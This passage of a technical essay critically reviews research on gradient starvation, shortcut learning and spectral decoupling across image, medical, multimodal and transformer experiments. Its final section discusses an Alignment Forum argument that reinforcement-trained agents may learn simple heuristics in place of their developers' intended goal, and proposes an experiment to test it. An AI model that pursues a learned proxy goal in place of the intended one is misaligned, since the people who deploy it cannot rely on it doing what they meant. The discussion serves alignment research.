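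The chosen settings also tilt the network towards one class, as they did on CelebA. The penalty is about 140 times as strong for benign tiles as for cancerous ones. If the network has one logit per tile, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 6 for cancerous tiles and about 1 for benign ones (2.6 if γ is a target for the margin). The weight-decay networks typically erred by classifying cancerous tiles as benign, so a tilt towards "cancer" would correct many of their mistakes.

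Gradient starvation should have been mild in this experiment. About 86% of the training tiles had no squares, so the network had to learn to recognise cancer regardless of the penalty.

### Slides from another hospital

In the main experiment, Pohjonen and colleagues trained neural networks on slides from Helsinki University Hospital and tested them on four sets of slides, each less similar to the training data than the one before. SD improved accuracy on all four, by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points. The 9.5-point gain was on 5,655 tiles from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

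This is better evidence than the squares because the networks used plain SD, and Pohjonen and colleagues chose its strength on validation tiles from their own hospital, without using the Dutch slides. The comparison is still slightly biased towards SD, since they tried six values for its penalty but report only one for weight decay.

Pohjonen and colleagues also investigated why the weight-decay networks failed on the Dutch slides. Laboratories stain tissue with haematoxylin, which colours the cell nuclei, and eosin, which colours much of the rest. The intensity of both stains varies between laboratories. When they weakened the eosin in the Dutch images, the weight-decay networks became more accurate. Matching the colours to those of the training slides raised the networks' accuracy by 7.5 points, which closed almost four fifths of the gap to spectral decoupling.

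So the weight-decay networks were mainly too sensitive to colour. Starvation could have caused this, if an easy colour cue had kept them from learning what cancerous cells look like. But a network that had learned both the colour cue and the cells' appearance would also fail if unusual colours outweighed everything else. The fixed cut-off of 50% that Pohjonen and colleagues used to measure accuracy may matter too. If unfamiliar staining pushes every output towards the same class, accuracy falls even when the network still gives cancerous tiles higher scores than the others.

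SD also helped with changes that have no obvious connection to a shortcut. It raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points on artificially blurred slides from Helsinki, and by 4.6 points on sharpened slides at the most severe setting. The training already included random sharpening, and that kind of augmentation (randomly altering the training images) had by itself raised accuracy by almost 40 points. SD made no difference on slides with weaker haematoxylin.

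### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

Chest X-rays provided a more direct test of shortcut learning. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 using a Spanish collection in which positive and negative images came from the same medical centres. They then added more than 100,000 negative images from one other centre, so a network could classify most training images by recognising where they came from.

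Pohjonen and colleagues measured performance on a separate international collection by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the images from the other centre lowered AUROC by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other, although it increased the number of training images more than tenfold. Spectral decoupling therefore did not reduce the harm from the shortcut, as they acknowledge.

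They nevertheless claim that SD performed better overall on both training sets, but the values in their text are higher for weight decay (0.812 and 0.747) than for SD (0.778 and 0.711). They may have swapped the labels, but the drop from one training set to the other is nearly the same for both methods.

SD is meant to help when an easy cue accounts for most of the labels. It failed with this shortcut but helped with differences in staining, so reducing starvation is unlikely to explain its success on the tissue slides. The settings may have been too weak, since Pohjonen and colleagues chose them on validation images in which the shortcut still worked. Anyone who doesn't know the shortcut in advance would have the same difficulty choosing settings.

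### Augmentation does much of the same work

*Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, used SD as a standard part of training and removed it to measure its effect. Five networks for each condition again learned to detect prostate cancer in Helsinki slides and were tested on images with artificially altered stains. Removing SD lowered AUROC by up to 25 percentage points under RandAugment and TrivialAugment, two common augmentation methods, and by up to four points under StrongAugment, the group's own method, which makes more and larger changes to each image.

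AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a shift towards one class cannot explain these differences. However, the 25-point drop is the largest across many combinations of stain intensity, and the weaker augmentation methods gave unstable results. On whole external datasets, the best and worst of five networks differed by up to 13 points with RandAugment and 12 with TrivialAugment, compared with 3 for StrongAugment.

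It is also hard to see how the logit penalty could have had such a large effect. The study trained all its networks with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 100% with a lower one. In the usual form of label smoothing, the study's setting makes the target 95% for two classes, which already gives the examples a common, finite margin of 2.94. Adding SD at the strength that Pohjonen and colleagues used, λ = 0.0001, lowers that margin by only about 0.006.

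When they removed SD, they also switched on weight decay, which may account for part of the drop. A third group of networks with neither SD nor weight decay would have separated the two effects. The 2021 experiments also lack such a group.

The success of StrongAugment is consistent with gradient starvation. Randomly changing the colours of the training images makes colour a less reliable cue, so the residuals stay larger and more gradient remains for learning the shape of the cells. But augmentation would also help a network that had learned about cells all along and merely gave colour too much weight. The study does show that strong augmentation makes SD much less important in practice.

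### Results on shared benchmarks

SD has been compared with other algorithms on DomainBed, a benchmark that trains a network on several kinds of images and tests it on a kind it has never seen, for instance on sketches after training on photographs, cartoons and paintings. The newest table with an SD result, in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024), reports an average accuracy of 65.6% on four datasets. The paper took most of its comparison figures from *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the SD averages in the two papers are identical, so this is not a new test.

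Chen and colleagues ran more than twenty methods on five datasets, with 60 trials for each unseen domain. All the networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. SD averaged 59.7%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. Only Chen and colleagues' own method did better, at 60.3%. SD's largest gain, from 38.8% to 42.0%, was on photographs of wild animals from new locations. On one dataset it scored slightly lower than ordinary training, 75.5% compared with 75.8%.

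A gain of 1.6 points is respectable on this benchmark, where more than half of the methods did no better than ordinary training. It is less clear which tuning rule was used, though neither of the two candidates uses the test domain. Chen and colleagues mention an 80:20 split of the images for training and validation, which suggests that they chose settings on the training domains. The 2024 paper labels the same figures as leave-one-domain-out selection, which uses each training domain in turn as the validation set.

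The rule for choosing settings can change the scores greatly. In the original DomainBed paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), IRM scored 10.1% on the digits with reversed colours and ordinary training scored 10.0%, with settings chosen on validation data from the training environments. In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, IRM scored 67.1% and SD scored similarly, but both were tuned on the reversed colours.

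Changing from photographs to sketches also differs from losing a shortcut. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), is more relevant to shortcuts. They gave every method the same architecture on each dataset and chose all settings by validation accuracy with the groups weighted equally. Choosing settings this way requires group labels or validation data without the bias, but ordinary training had the same advantage.

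| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| SD | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |

The figures are accuracies averaged over groups, so they are higher than the worst-group accuracies in earlier sections. The figures for CelebA and GQA-OOD, a dataset of questions about photographs, come from single runs. The group DRO figure for GQA-OOD averages the results from four ways of defining the groups. With the simplest definition, which only separates common answers from rare ones, group DRO matched SD at 46.9%.

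On CelebA, SD did as well as group DRO without using gender labels in training. But Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods group by group and found that improvements on blond hair came with losses on other hair colours. They conclude that the methods shift predictions towards one class instead of learning the signal better. This supports the suspicion that part of SD's gain in the original CelebA experiment came from a shift towards "blond".

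Biased MNIST is the more revealing dataset. Each image contains a digit and seven misleading cues, such as the background colour, texture and shapes around the digit. Each cue matches the digit in 70% of the training images. If the cues vary independently, a classifier that combined all seven would be right on more than 95% of the training images without recognising the digit, so few images would keep large residuals. Starvation should be severe here, yet SD scored slightly lower than ordinary training over three runs. Learning from Failure gained almost 15 points, so improvement was possible.

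The fairest evidence that spectral decoupling reduces reliance on shortcuts is still the comparison in which Puli and colleagues chose the settings using only class labels.

### An older name for the penalty

Pezeshki and colleagues also reported that SD more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to mislead the network. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had already tried penalising the size of the logits, as SD does, to defend against such images in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They called the method "logit squeezing", and tried it after noticing that networks seemed to become more robust when they predicted smaller logits.

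Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues disputed the benefit in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Many robustness tests use the network's own gradient to search for a small change to the input that produces an error. The search can fail because no such change exists, or because the gradient no longer leads to it. Mosbach and colleagues found that logit squeezing makes the search harder "without providing actual robustness". They also warned that the results of a common gradient-based test depend heavily on its settings.

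Other researchers disagree about how far this is true. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that very strong squeezing made networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as robust as adversarial training did, which trains on altered images. Its plots of the loss for a squeezed CIFAR-10 network show no signs of an obstructed search. However, its CIFAR-100 figures come from tests that use the cross-entropy loss, the kind of evidence that Mosbach and colleagues distrust. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) says that squeezing seems to hide the gradient, but that it also slightly improves robustness in tests that don't use gradients.

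All of these papers predate the publication of SD in *Gradient Starvation* and concern logit squeezing, so they do not show that its CIFAR result is wrong, but they do mean it needs to be confirmed with a test that does not use gradients. Choosing the penalty partly by accuracy on the altered images adds to the doubt, because it would favour a setting that obstructs the search for such images as readily as one that moves the boundary away from the data.

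### Telling the reasons apart

Lower confidence alone cannot explain SD's accuracy gains. Dividing every logit by ten makes a network much less confident but changes neither the predicted classes nor the order of the scores. Lower confidence can improve accuracy only by affecting training. One could test for such an effect by stopping an ordinary network's training when its average confidence equals that of a network trained with SD, then comparing the two. Early stopping lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA, which hints at how this comparison might turn out.

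Tuning and class tilt are easy to test for. Ordinary training should have as many settings to choose from as SD, including a decision threshold, and the settings should be chosen without group labels. Any gap that remains is then due to something else. The work of Puli and colleagues suggests that some gap would remain, though their comparison did not meet all of these conditions.

Separating the effect of even margins from that of decoupling is harder, because SD produces both. The earlier section on margins proposed a penalty that evens out the margins but lets them all grow. Chen and colleagues tested a similar penalty while studying their own method. It draws each image's logits towards the current average for its class, which evens out the logits within a class but puts no fixed limit on their size. On three DomainBed datasets, it raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 59.7%. SD's results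 on the same datasets average 60.4%, so the penalty achieved about three fifths of SD's gain.

This is only weak support for the margin account. A third penalty, which draws the internal features towards their class average, did equally well at 59.8%, so almost any pressure towards uniformity may help on these datasets. These datasets also have no known shortcut, so running the same three penalties on Waterbirds or CelebA would be more informative.

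Training on images in which colour and shape both predict every label would distinguish the accounts more clearly. No training image would contradict the favoured cue, so SD would have no gap in margins to close between ordinary examples and counterexamples. If SD works by evening out margins, it should make little difference here. If it works by preventing one cue from starving the other, networks trained with SD should rely more on the neglected cue than networks trained without it when the two cues disagree in the test images. Refitting the last layer of both sets of networks would then show where the change occurred. If the neglected cue is equally easy to recover from both, SD changed only how much weight the last layer gave it.

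## Whether starvation occurs in networks that learn their own features

The theorem on starvation treats a network's features as fixed, but ordinary networks learn theirs during training. A feature that gets too little gradient may never form, as seems to have happened to the XOR feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment. A model needs at least two layers that learn together to explain that outcome.

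### Growth in proportion to size

The smallest such model gives each cue two weights in a row. Take the 3:1 example again, with inputs equal to the label times (3, 1), and replace each weight wⱼ with a product uⱼ · vⱼ:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

The gradient for u₁ contains v₁ as a factor, and the gradient for v₁ contains u₁, because neither weight has any effect without the other. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and under very short steps their product grows at the rate

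wⱼ′ = 2 · r · |xⱼ| · wⱼ

In the linear classifier, a weight grew at the rate r · |xⱼ|, regardless of its size. Here the rate also increases with the weight, so an early lead compounds. In the time the weak cue's weight doubles, the strong cue's weight grows eightfold. This effect is absent in the NTK regime because the weights hardly move relative to their size, which keeps the growth rate from changing.

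Suppose both products start at 0.01 and training stops at 99% confidence. The strong cue then supplies 4.54 of the 4.595 margin and the weak cue only 0.05, a ratio of 85:1 instead of the linear classifier's 9:1. The weak cue on its own gives 51% confidence. A network trained equally long on the weak cue alone reaches 83%, so the strong cue's presence causes nearly all of the shortfall.

Smaller starting weights make the imbalance worse. With both products starting at 0.0001, the ratio at 99% confidence is about 1,850:1. The ratio also keeps rising for as long as training continues.

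### A race between features

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove a related result for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has three patches in no fixed order. One contains the core feature, which always matches the label, another contains a stronger shortcut that usually matches it, and the third contains noise. The network cubes each filter's response to each patch and adds up the results. Because the derivative of a cube is a square, each feature grows early in training according to

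x′ = A · x²

where x is the filter's response to the feature, and A depends on the feature's strength and how often it matches the label.

Under this rule, the gap between two features widens even if they have the same A. If A is 1 and they start at 0.10 and 0.11, a 10% difference, the smaller one has only reached about 1 when the larger one reaches 10.

Deng and colleagues prove that by the time the network has learned the shortcut, its response to the core feature is still about as small as it was at the start. The network therefore gets the counterexamples wrong. If the shortcut matches the label in a share α of the examples, their analysis predicts that it wins whenever

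(core strength)³ < (shortcut strength)³ · (2α − 1)

For α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut wins even if the core feature is 96% as strong.

The theorem shows that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature, but not that the shortcut suppresses the core feature. The bounds on the core feature's growth do not depend on the shortcut, and the theorem covers training only until the network has just learned the shortcut. The core feature would have been about as small at that point without a shortcut. Whether starvation occurs depends on how the core feature grows afterward, when the residuals have shrunk.

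Deng and colleagues also propose a remedy that makes compounding favor the core feature. They train first on a small subset of the data in which the shortcut is uninformative, then add the rest in stages. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 2.8% over the best earlier method. Giving the core feature a head start would help whether or not the shortcut later starves it.

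### From a head start to suppression

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training past this point in their XOR model. In the first phase, nothing suppresses the core feature yet, and both features grow at a similar proportional rate. But the shortcut gets a much larger initial push because its input correlates with the label by itself, while neither XOR input does. With d inputs, the initial push towards the core feature is smaller by a factor of about √d.

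The suppression begins in the second phase, when the main term in the bound on the core feature's growth contains the factor exp(−m), where m is the average margin on ordinary examples. The core feature can therefore grow less as the network uses the shortcut more confidently. This is starvation in the original sense, and it occurs in a network that learns its own features through ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

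The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In that case, the network still gets almost every counterexample wrong after roughly as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured the slowdown for shortcuts of different reliability. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label is the product of ten of these numbers, called their parity, and the shortcut is the parity of four others. Parity is a demanding test because knowing only some of the numbers gives no clue to their product. The researchers trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons with cross-entropy, using new examples at every step so that it could not memorise any. In the control data, the shortcut matched the label only half the time.

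The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. Reliability made little difference up to a certain level, after which the training time rose steeply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning of that feature. Since the control had the same inputs and core feature, the delay must come from the shortcut's correlation with the label.

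A calculation by Qiu and colleagues ties this delay to the residuals. Let q be the share of counterexamples. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut and predicts with the confidence it warrants, 1 − q, while the rest contributes almost nothing. The residual is then q on ordinary examples and 1 − q on counterexamples, and its average is

(1 − q) · q + q · (1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

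A network that gives both classes equal probability has an average residual of one half. Learning the shortcut therefore reduces the gradient for the core feature to 4q(1 − q) of its former size, which is 36% for q = 0.1 and about 4% for q = 0.01.

### Delay or permanent loss

The counterexamples keep the average residual above zero as long as the network cannot memorise them, so the network should still learn the core feature, though late. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same pattern in simulations with enough counterexamples. The shortcut's weights grew first and then shrank, and some neurons began to compute XOR.

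For a simplified version of their model with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate how long the delay lasts. Once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium, the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) · log((1 − q)/q)

The first factor is again the average residual. The logarithm comes from the neuron's output weight. This weight is larger when the shortcut is more reliable, which slightly speeds up learning of the core feature. The table combines the two calculations, with the core feature's weight starting at 0.01.

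| Share of counterexamples | Gradient left for the core feature | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

With a hundredth as many counterexamples, the delay is about 30 times as long. That is far milder than the delay in the linear 3:1 example, where no example contradicted the strong cue.

These results depend on an endless supply of new examples. On datasets of limited size, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance. A plausible reason is that the network memorises the few counterexamples it has, and the delay may then last for the rest of training.

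A small network could also fail to learn the core feature because it has too few neurons. Qiu and colleagues found that their network split into two groups of neurons, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. They proved, under an assumption about the sizes of the weights, that late in training the shortcut neurons receive no gradient from the core inputs. If most neurons have already learned the shortcut, too few may remain to learn the core feature.

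The network does not usually unlearn the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut stopped growing once the network's predictions agreed more with the core feature than with the shortcut. It then stayed in place if it was highly reliable, and faded only when it predicted the correct label about 60% of the time.

The loss function can explain this. Suppose the core feature adds the same large margin to every example, while the shortcut adds an amount c to ordinary examples and subtracts it from counterexamples. The loss is lowest when the two groups pull equally hard on c, which for a large core margin means

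c = ½ · log((1 − q)/q)

This is half of what the shortcut contributed before the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues write that the contribution falls to zero in this limit, but setting the derivative of their loss to zero gives half the earlier contribution. For q = 0.1, c is 1.10, the value at which the shortcut's weight settled in the four-point example. For q = 0.4, c is 0.20, which fits the fading they observed.

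The order of learning is less distinct when the network can learn a feature in stages. Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" functions, in which learning each input makes the next one easier to learn. The network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, so no early phase relied on the shortcut alone. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which look for counterexamples to the shortcut among the errors a network makes early in training. On the staircase task, the examples these methods picked out overlapped poorly with the real counterexamples.

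### Learning rates

If counterexamples limit starvation, anything that increases their influence should help the core feature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), argue that large learning rates increase this influence. They trained five kinds of network on image datasets with known shortcuts, such as pairs of digits in which the dimmer digit determines the label and the brighter one usually matches it. Accuracy on test images without the correlation generally rose with the learning rate, until training became unstable. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same trend on CelebA.

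Barsbey and colleagues' explanation is that, while the network follows the shortcut, large steps make its logits grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on the counterexamples. These errors then dominate the loss. In support, they found that networks did better on the test images if counterexamples had made up a larger share of the loss at its peak.

Overconfidence weakens the shortcut without directly increasing the gradient for the core feature. Suppose 10% of examples are counterexamples and the network has 90% confidence in the shortcut. The residuals are then 0.1 for ordinary examples and 0.9 for counterexamples, so the two groups pull equally hard on the shortcut's weight, in opposite directions. If every logit doubles, the residuals become 0.012 and 0.988, and the counterexamples pull nine times as hard as the ordinary examples, which drives the shortcut's weight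 down. But the average residual, which scales the gradient for the core feature, falls from 0.18 to 0.11.

This account seems to conflict with the earlier ones. Spectral decoupling penalises the large logits that Barsbey and colleagues consider helpful, and Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate works by keeping margins from growing. Both accounts could be right if the logits grow quickly at first and large updates then reduce them. Recording the margins of both groups of examples throughout training would show whether this happens. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is far from complete. Their mechanism also needs counterexamples to the shortcut, so it cannot help when the shortcut is always right.

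### Optimisers and irrelevant inputs

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared optimisers on synthetic tasks, using a network with one hidden layer. The main three were gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and Muon, a newer method that evens out the size of the update across the directions of a weight matrix.

In one task, the label is the majority vote of 17 noisy signs, and a single stronger cue agrees with the label in about 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Test accuracy was 67% with momentum and with Adam, and 62% with Muon. When Zhang and Liu removed the cue from training, test accuracy reached about 80% with all three optimizers. The network could evidently learn to use the signs but relied on the cue when it was available.

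That drop does not by itself show starvation. The network finds the right label only about 80% of the time from the votes alone, so a cue that is right 90% of the time adds useful information. Even a network that had learned to use the votes as well as possible would follow the cue in close cases, and would lose accuracy when the cue stopped working. Zhang and Liu measured accuracy and sensitivity to the cue, but not gradients.

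Another of their tasks has no shortcut, but 3,044 of its 3,124 inputs are irrelevant to the label. In the hardest examples, simpler relations don't help predict the label. Accuracy on these examples stayed at about 50% with all twenty optimiser configurations they tried. They then kept the irrelevant inputs but froze the first-layer weights for those inputs at their random starting values, and accuracy on the hardest examples rose to 68–71% with the three main optimisers. Blanking out the irrelevant inputs after ordinary training did not help.

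Starvation by noise would explain this result. With 8,192 training examples, a network can use the irrelevant inputs to memorise individual examples, which shrinks their residuals before the network has learned the difficult relation. Freezing the weights makes memorisation harder and keeps the residuals large.

Zhang and Liu, however, leave the mechanism open. One other possibility is that the irrelevant inputs matter because they affect which neurons are active. Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, so the benefit may come from having fewer weights to adjust, regardless of which inputs they connect to. Zhang and Liu recommend a control with the same number of trainable weights. Tracking the residuals on the hardest examples would test the starvation explanation more directly.

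Another task mixed misleading cues with irrelevant inputs. Removing both still left accuracy on the hardest examples between 51% and 52%, so competition cannot explain that failure. The hardest examples were rarer in this task, and their signal was weaker.

### Text and images that share an error

Networks that combine several kinds of data are a natural place to look for starvation, because each kind has its own branch but all the branches share one prediction error. In *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks that classify items such as products from their text, their images and their links to other items. They prove that the gradient reaching the weaker branch is at most a constant times the size of the shared prediction error. If text alone predicts the category well, this error soon becomes small, and the image branch receives little gradient to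 learn from.

Their bound has a second factor, which is unrelated to starvation in this sense. Each graph layer averages an item's features with those of its neighbours and weakens the gradient on its way back to a branch. Yan and colleagues therefore compared designs that send everything through the graph layers with one that also lets each branch bypass them. On a grocery dataset, the bypass gave the branches large gradients that soon faded. When they added a separate loss for each branch, so that the image branch had its own error, the gradients stayed substantial.

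Gradients also fade when a branch has learned all it can, so a fading gradient alone does not prove starvation. Yan and colleagues therefore corrupted the stronger type of data at test time, which forced the network to rely on the weaker one. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when the network misses members of a class or wrongly assigns items to it.

| Dataset | Intact data, shared loss only | Intact data, separate losses added | Corrupted data, shared loss only | Corrupted data, separate losses added |
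|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 53.0 | 53.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Grocery | 81.2 | 80.8 | 12.4 | 40.3 |
| Toys | 80.9 | 81.5 | 37.7 | 56.0 |
| Reddit | 84.4 | 83.5 | 49.9 | 60.1 |

The separate losses made little difference on intact data but helped on corrupted data in all four datasets. This fits a network whose weaker branch is undertrained, which hurts performance only when the stronger branch fails.

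It is less clear whether the shared loss left the weaker branch untrained or whether that branch learned but was outweighed by the other. The network averages its branches' predictions, so a bad prediction from corrupted text can outweigh a good one from the image. Removing the text branch's prediction instead of corrupting its input, or fitting a new classifier to the image branch alone, would distinguish the two cases. A rival method that rescales the gradients to balance the branches did not help on the corrupted grocery data, scoring 10.0. Yan and colleagues suggest that rescaling is too late after the graph layers have mixed the features.

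### Starvation without a vanishing residual

Yan and colleagues keep the original mechanism, but others use the name for different ones. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) apply it to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They argue that frequent patterns, such as punctuation in program code, "starve" the harder task of working out which earlier definition a variable refers to. They attribute this partly to curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends in a given direction, because directions with high curvature have larger gradients and dominate the update. But in the quadratic approximation they use, gradient descent moves along each direction independently of the others, just as it learns each kernel feature independently under squared loss. Unequal curvature therefore makes some features slow to learn without any competition between them. Zhao and Du also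 point to attention, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. Attention weights add up to one, and the gradient for each attention score is proportional to its weight. If punctuation gets nearly all the attention, it does suppress learning about the relevant definition, which gets almost no gradient because its attention weight is small, even when the residual is large.

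In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, Zhao and Du tracked the gradients reaching the representations of variables and of syntax tokens. The gradients for variables stayed low while the loss was still high, then rose suddenly. The model learned variable references sooner when Zhao and Du suppressed the gradients on syntax tokens or removed those tokens from the data. They also examined checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-160M, a small public language model. The gradient on its attention weights was at first almost unrelated to the direction that would link a variable to its definition, but became steadily more aligned with it from about step 20,000. This shows a delay in a real language model, but doesn't establish that syntax caused it.

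### The argument about learned goals

Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have extended the idea of starvation from features to goals. They argue that an agent trained by reinforcement, which means adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, first picks up simple heuristics that work in most situations. Once the agent earns nearly all the available reward this way, there is little pressure to learn the intended goal. Suppose a game rewards an agent for collecting a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that runs to the right earns the full reward, so there is little pressure for it to learn to look for coins.

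The argument depends on what an agent learns first, so it can also be reassuring. If an agent learned the intended goal first, that goal might starve a harmful one that would have earned the same reward.

Results from image classifiers do not establish either version. An experimenter can vary colour and shape separately in an image and measure which one the prediction depends on. But an agent's goal can only be inferred from its choices across many situations, and several goals may fit the same choices. Pretraining also complicates the analogy, because a language model may already represent what its developers want when reinforcement learning begins. Starvation could then limit only how much the model uses that representation.

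The gradient formula also changes in reinforcement learning. If an agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, its expected reward is p, the probability that it chooses the right action. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). At p = 99%, this slope is 4% of its value at p = 50%, so situations that a heuristic handles well soon contribute little gradient, as they do under cross-entropy.

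When the heuristic fails under cross-entropy, a confident mistake has a residual close to 1, which is why counterexamples limit starvation. In this reinforcement learning example, however, an agent that picks the right action only 1% of the time has the same small slope as one that picks it 99% of the time, because it rarely tries the action that earns the reward. Counterexamples may therefore protect a reinforcement learner less than a classifier, unless something keeps the agent exploring.

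None of the experiments above trained an agent on rewards. Zhao and Du come closest to a test in language models, but they studied references to variables, and their mechanism is not the vanishing residual that the argument relies on. A direct test could borrow the design of Kamin's blocking experiment. One group of agents would first learn to run right in levels that reward reaching the end, then train on levels where a coin at the end earns the reward. A second group would train only on the coin levels. Both groups would then play levels with the coin elsewhere. If an early heuristic removes the pressure to learn the goal, the first group should go for the coin less often than the second, even with the same amount of training on coin levels.
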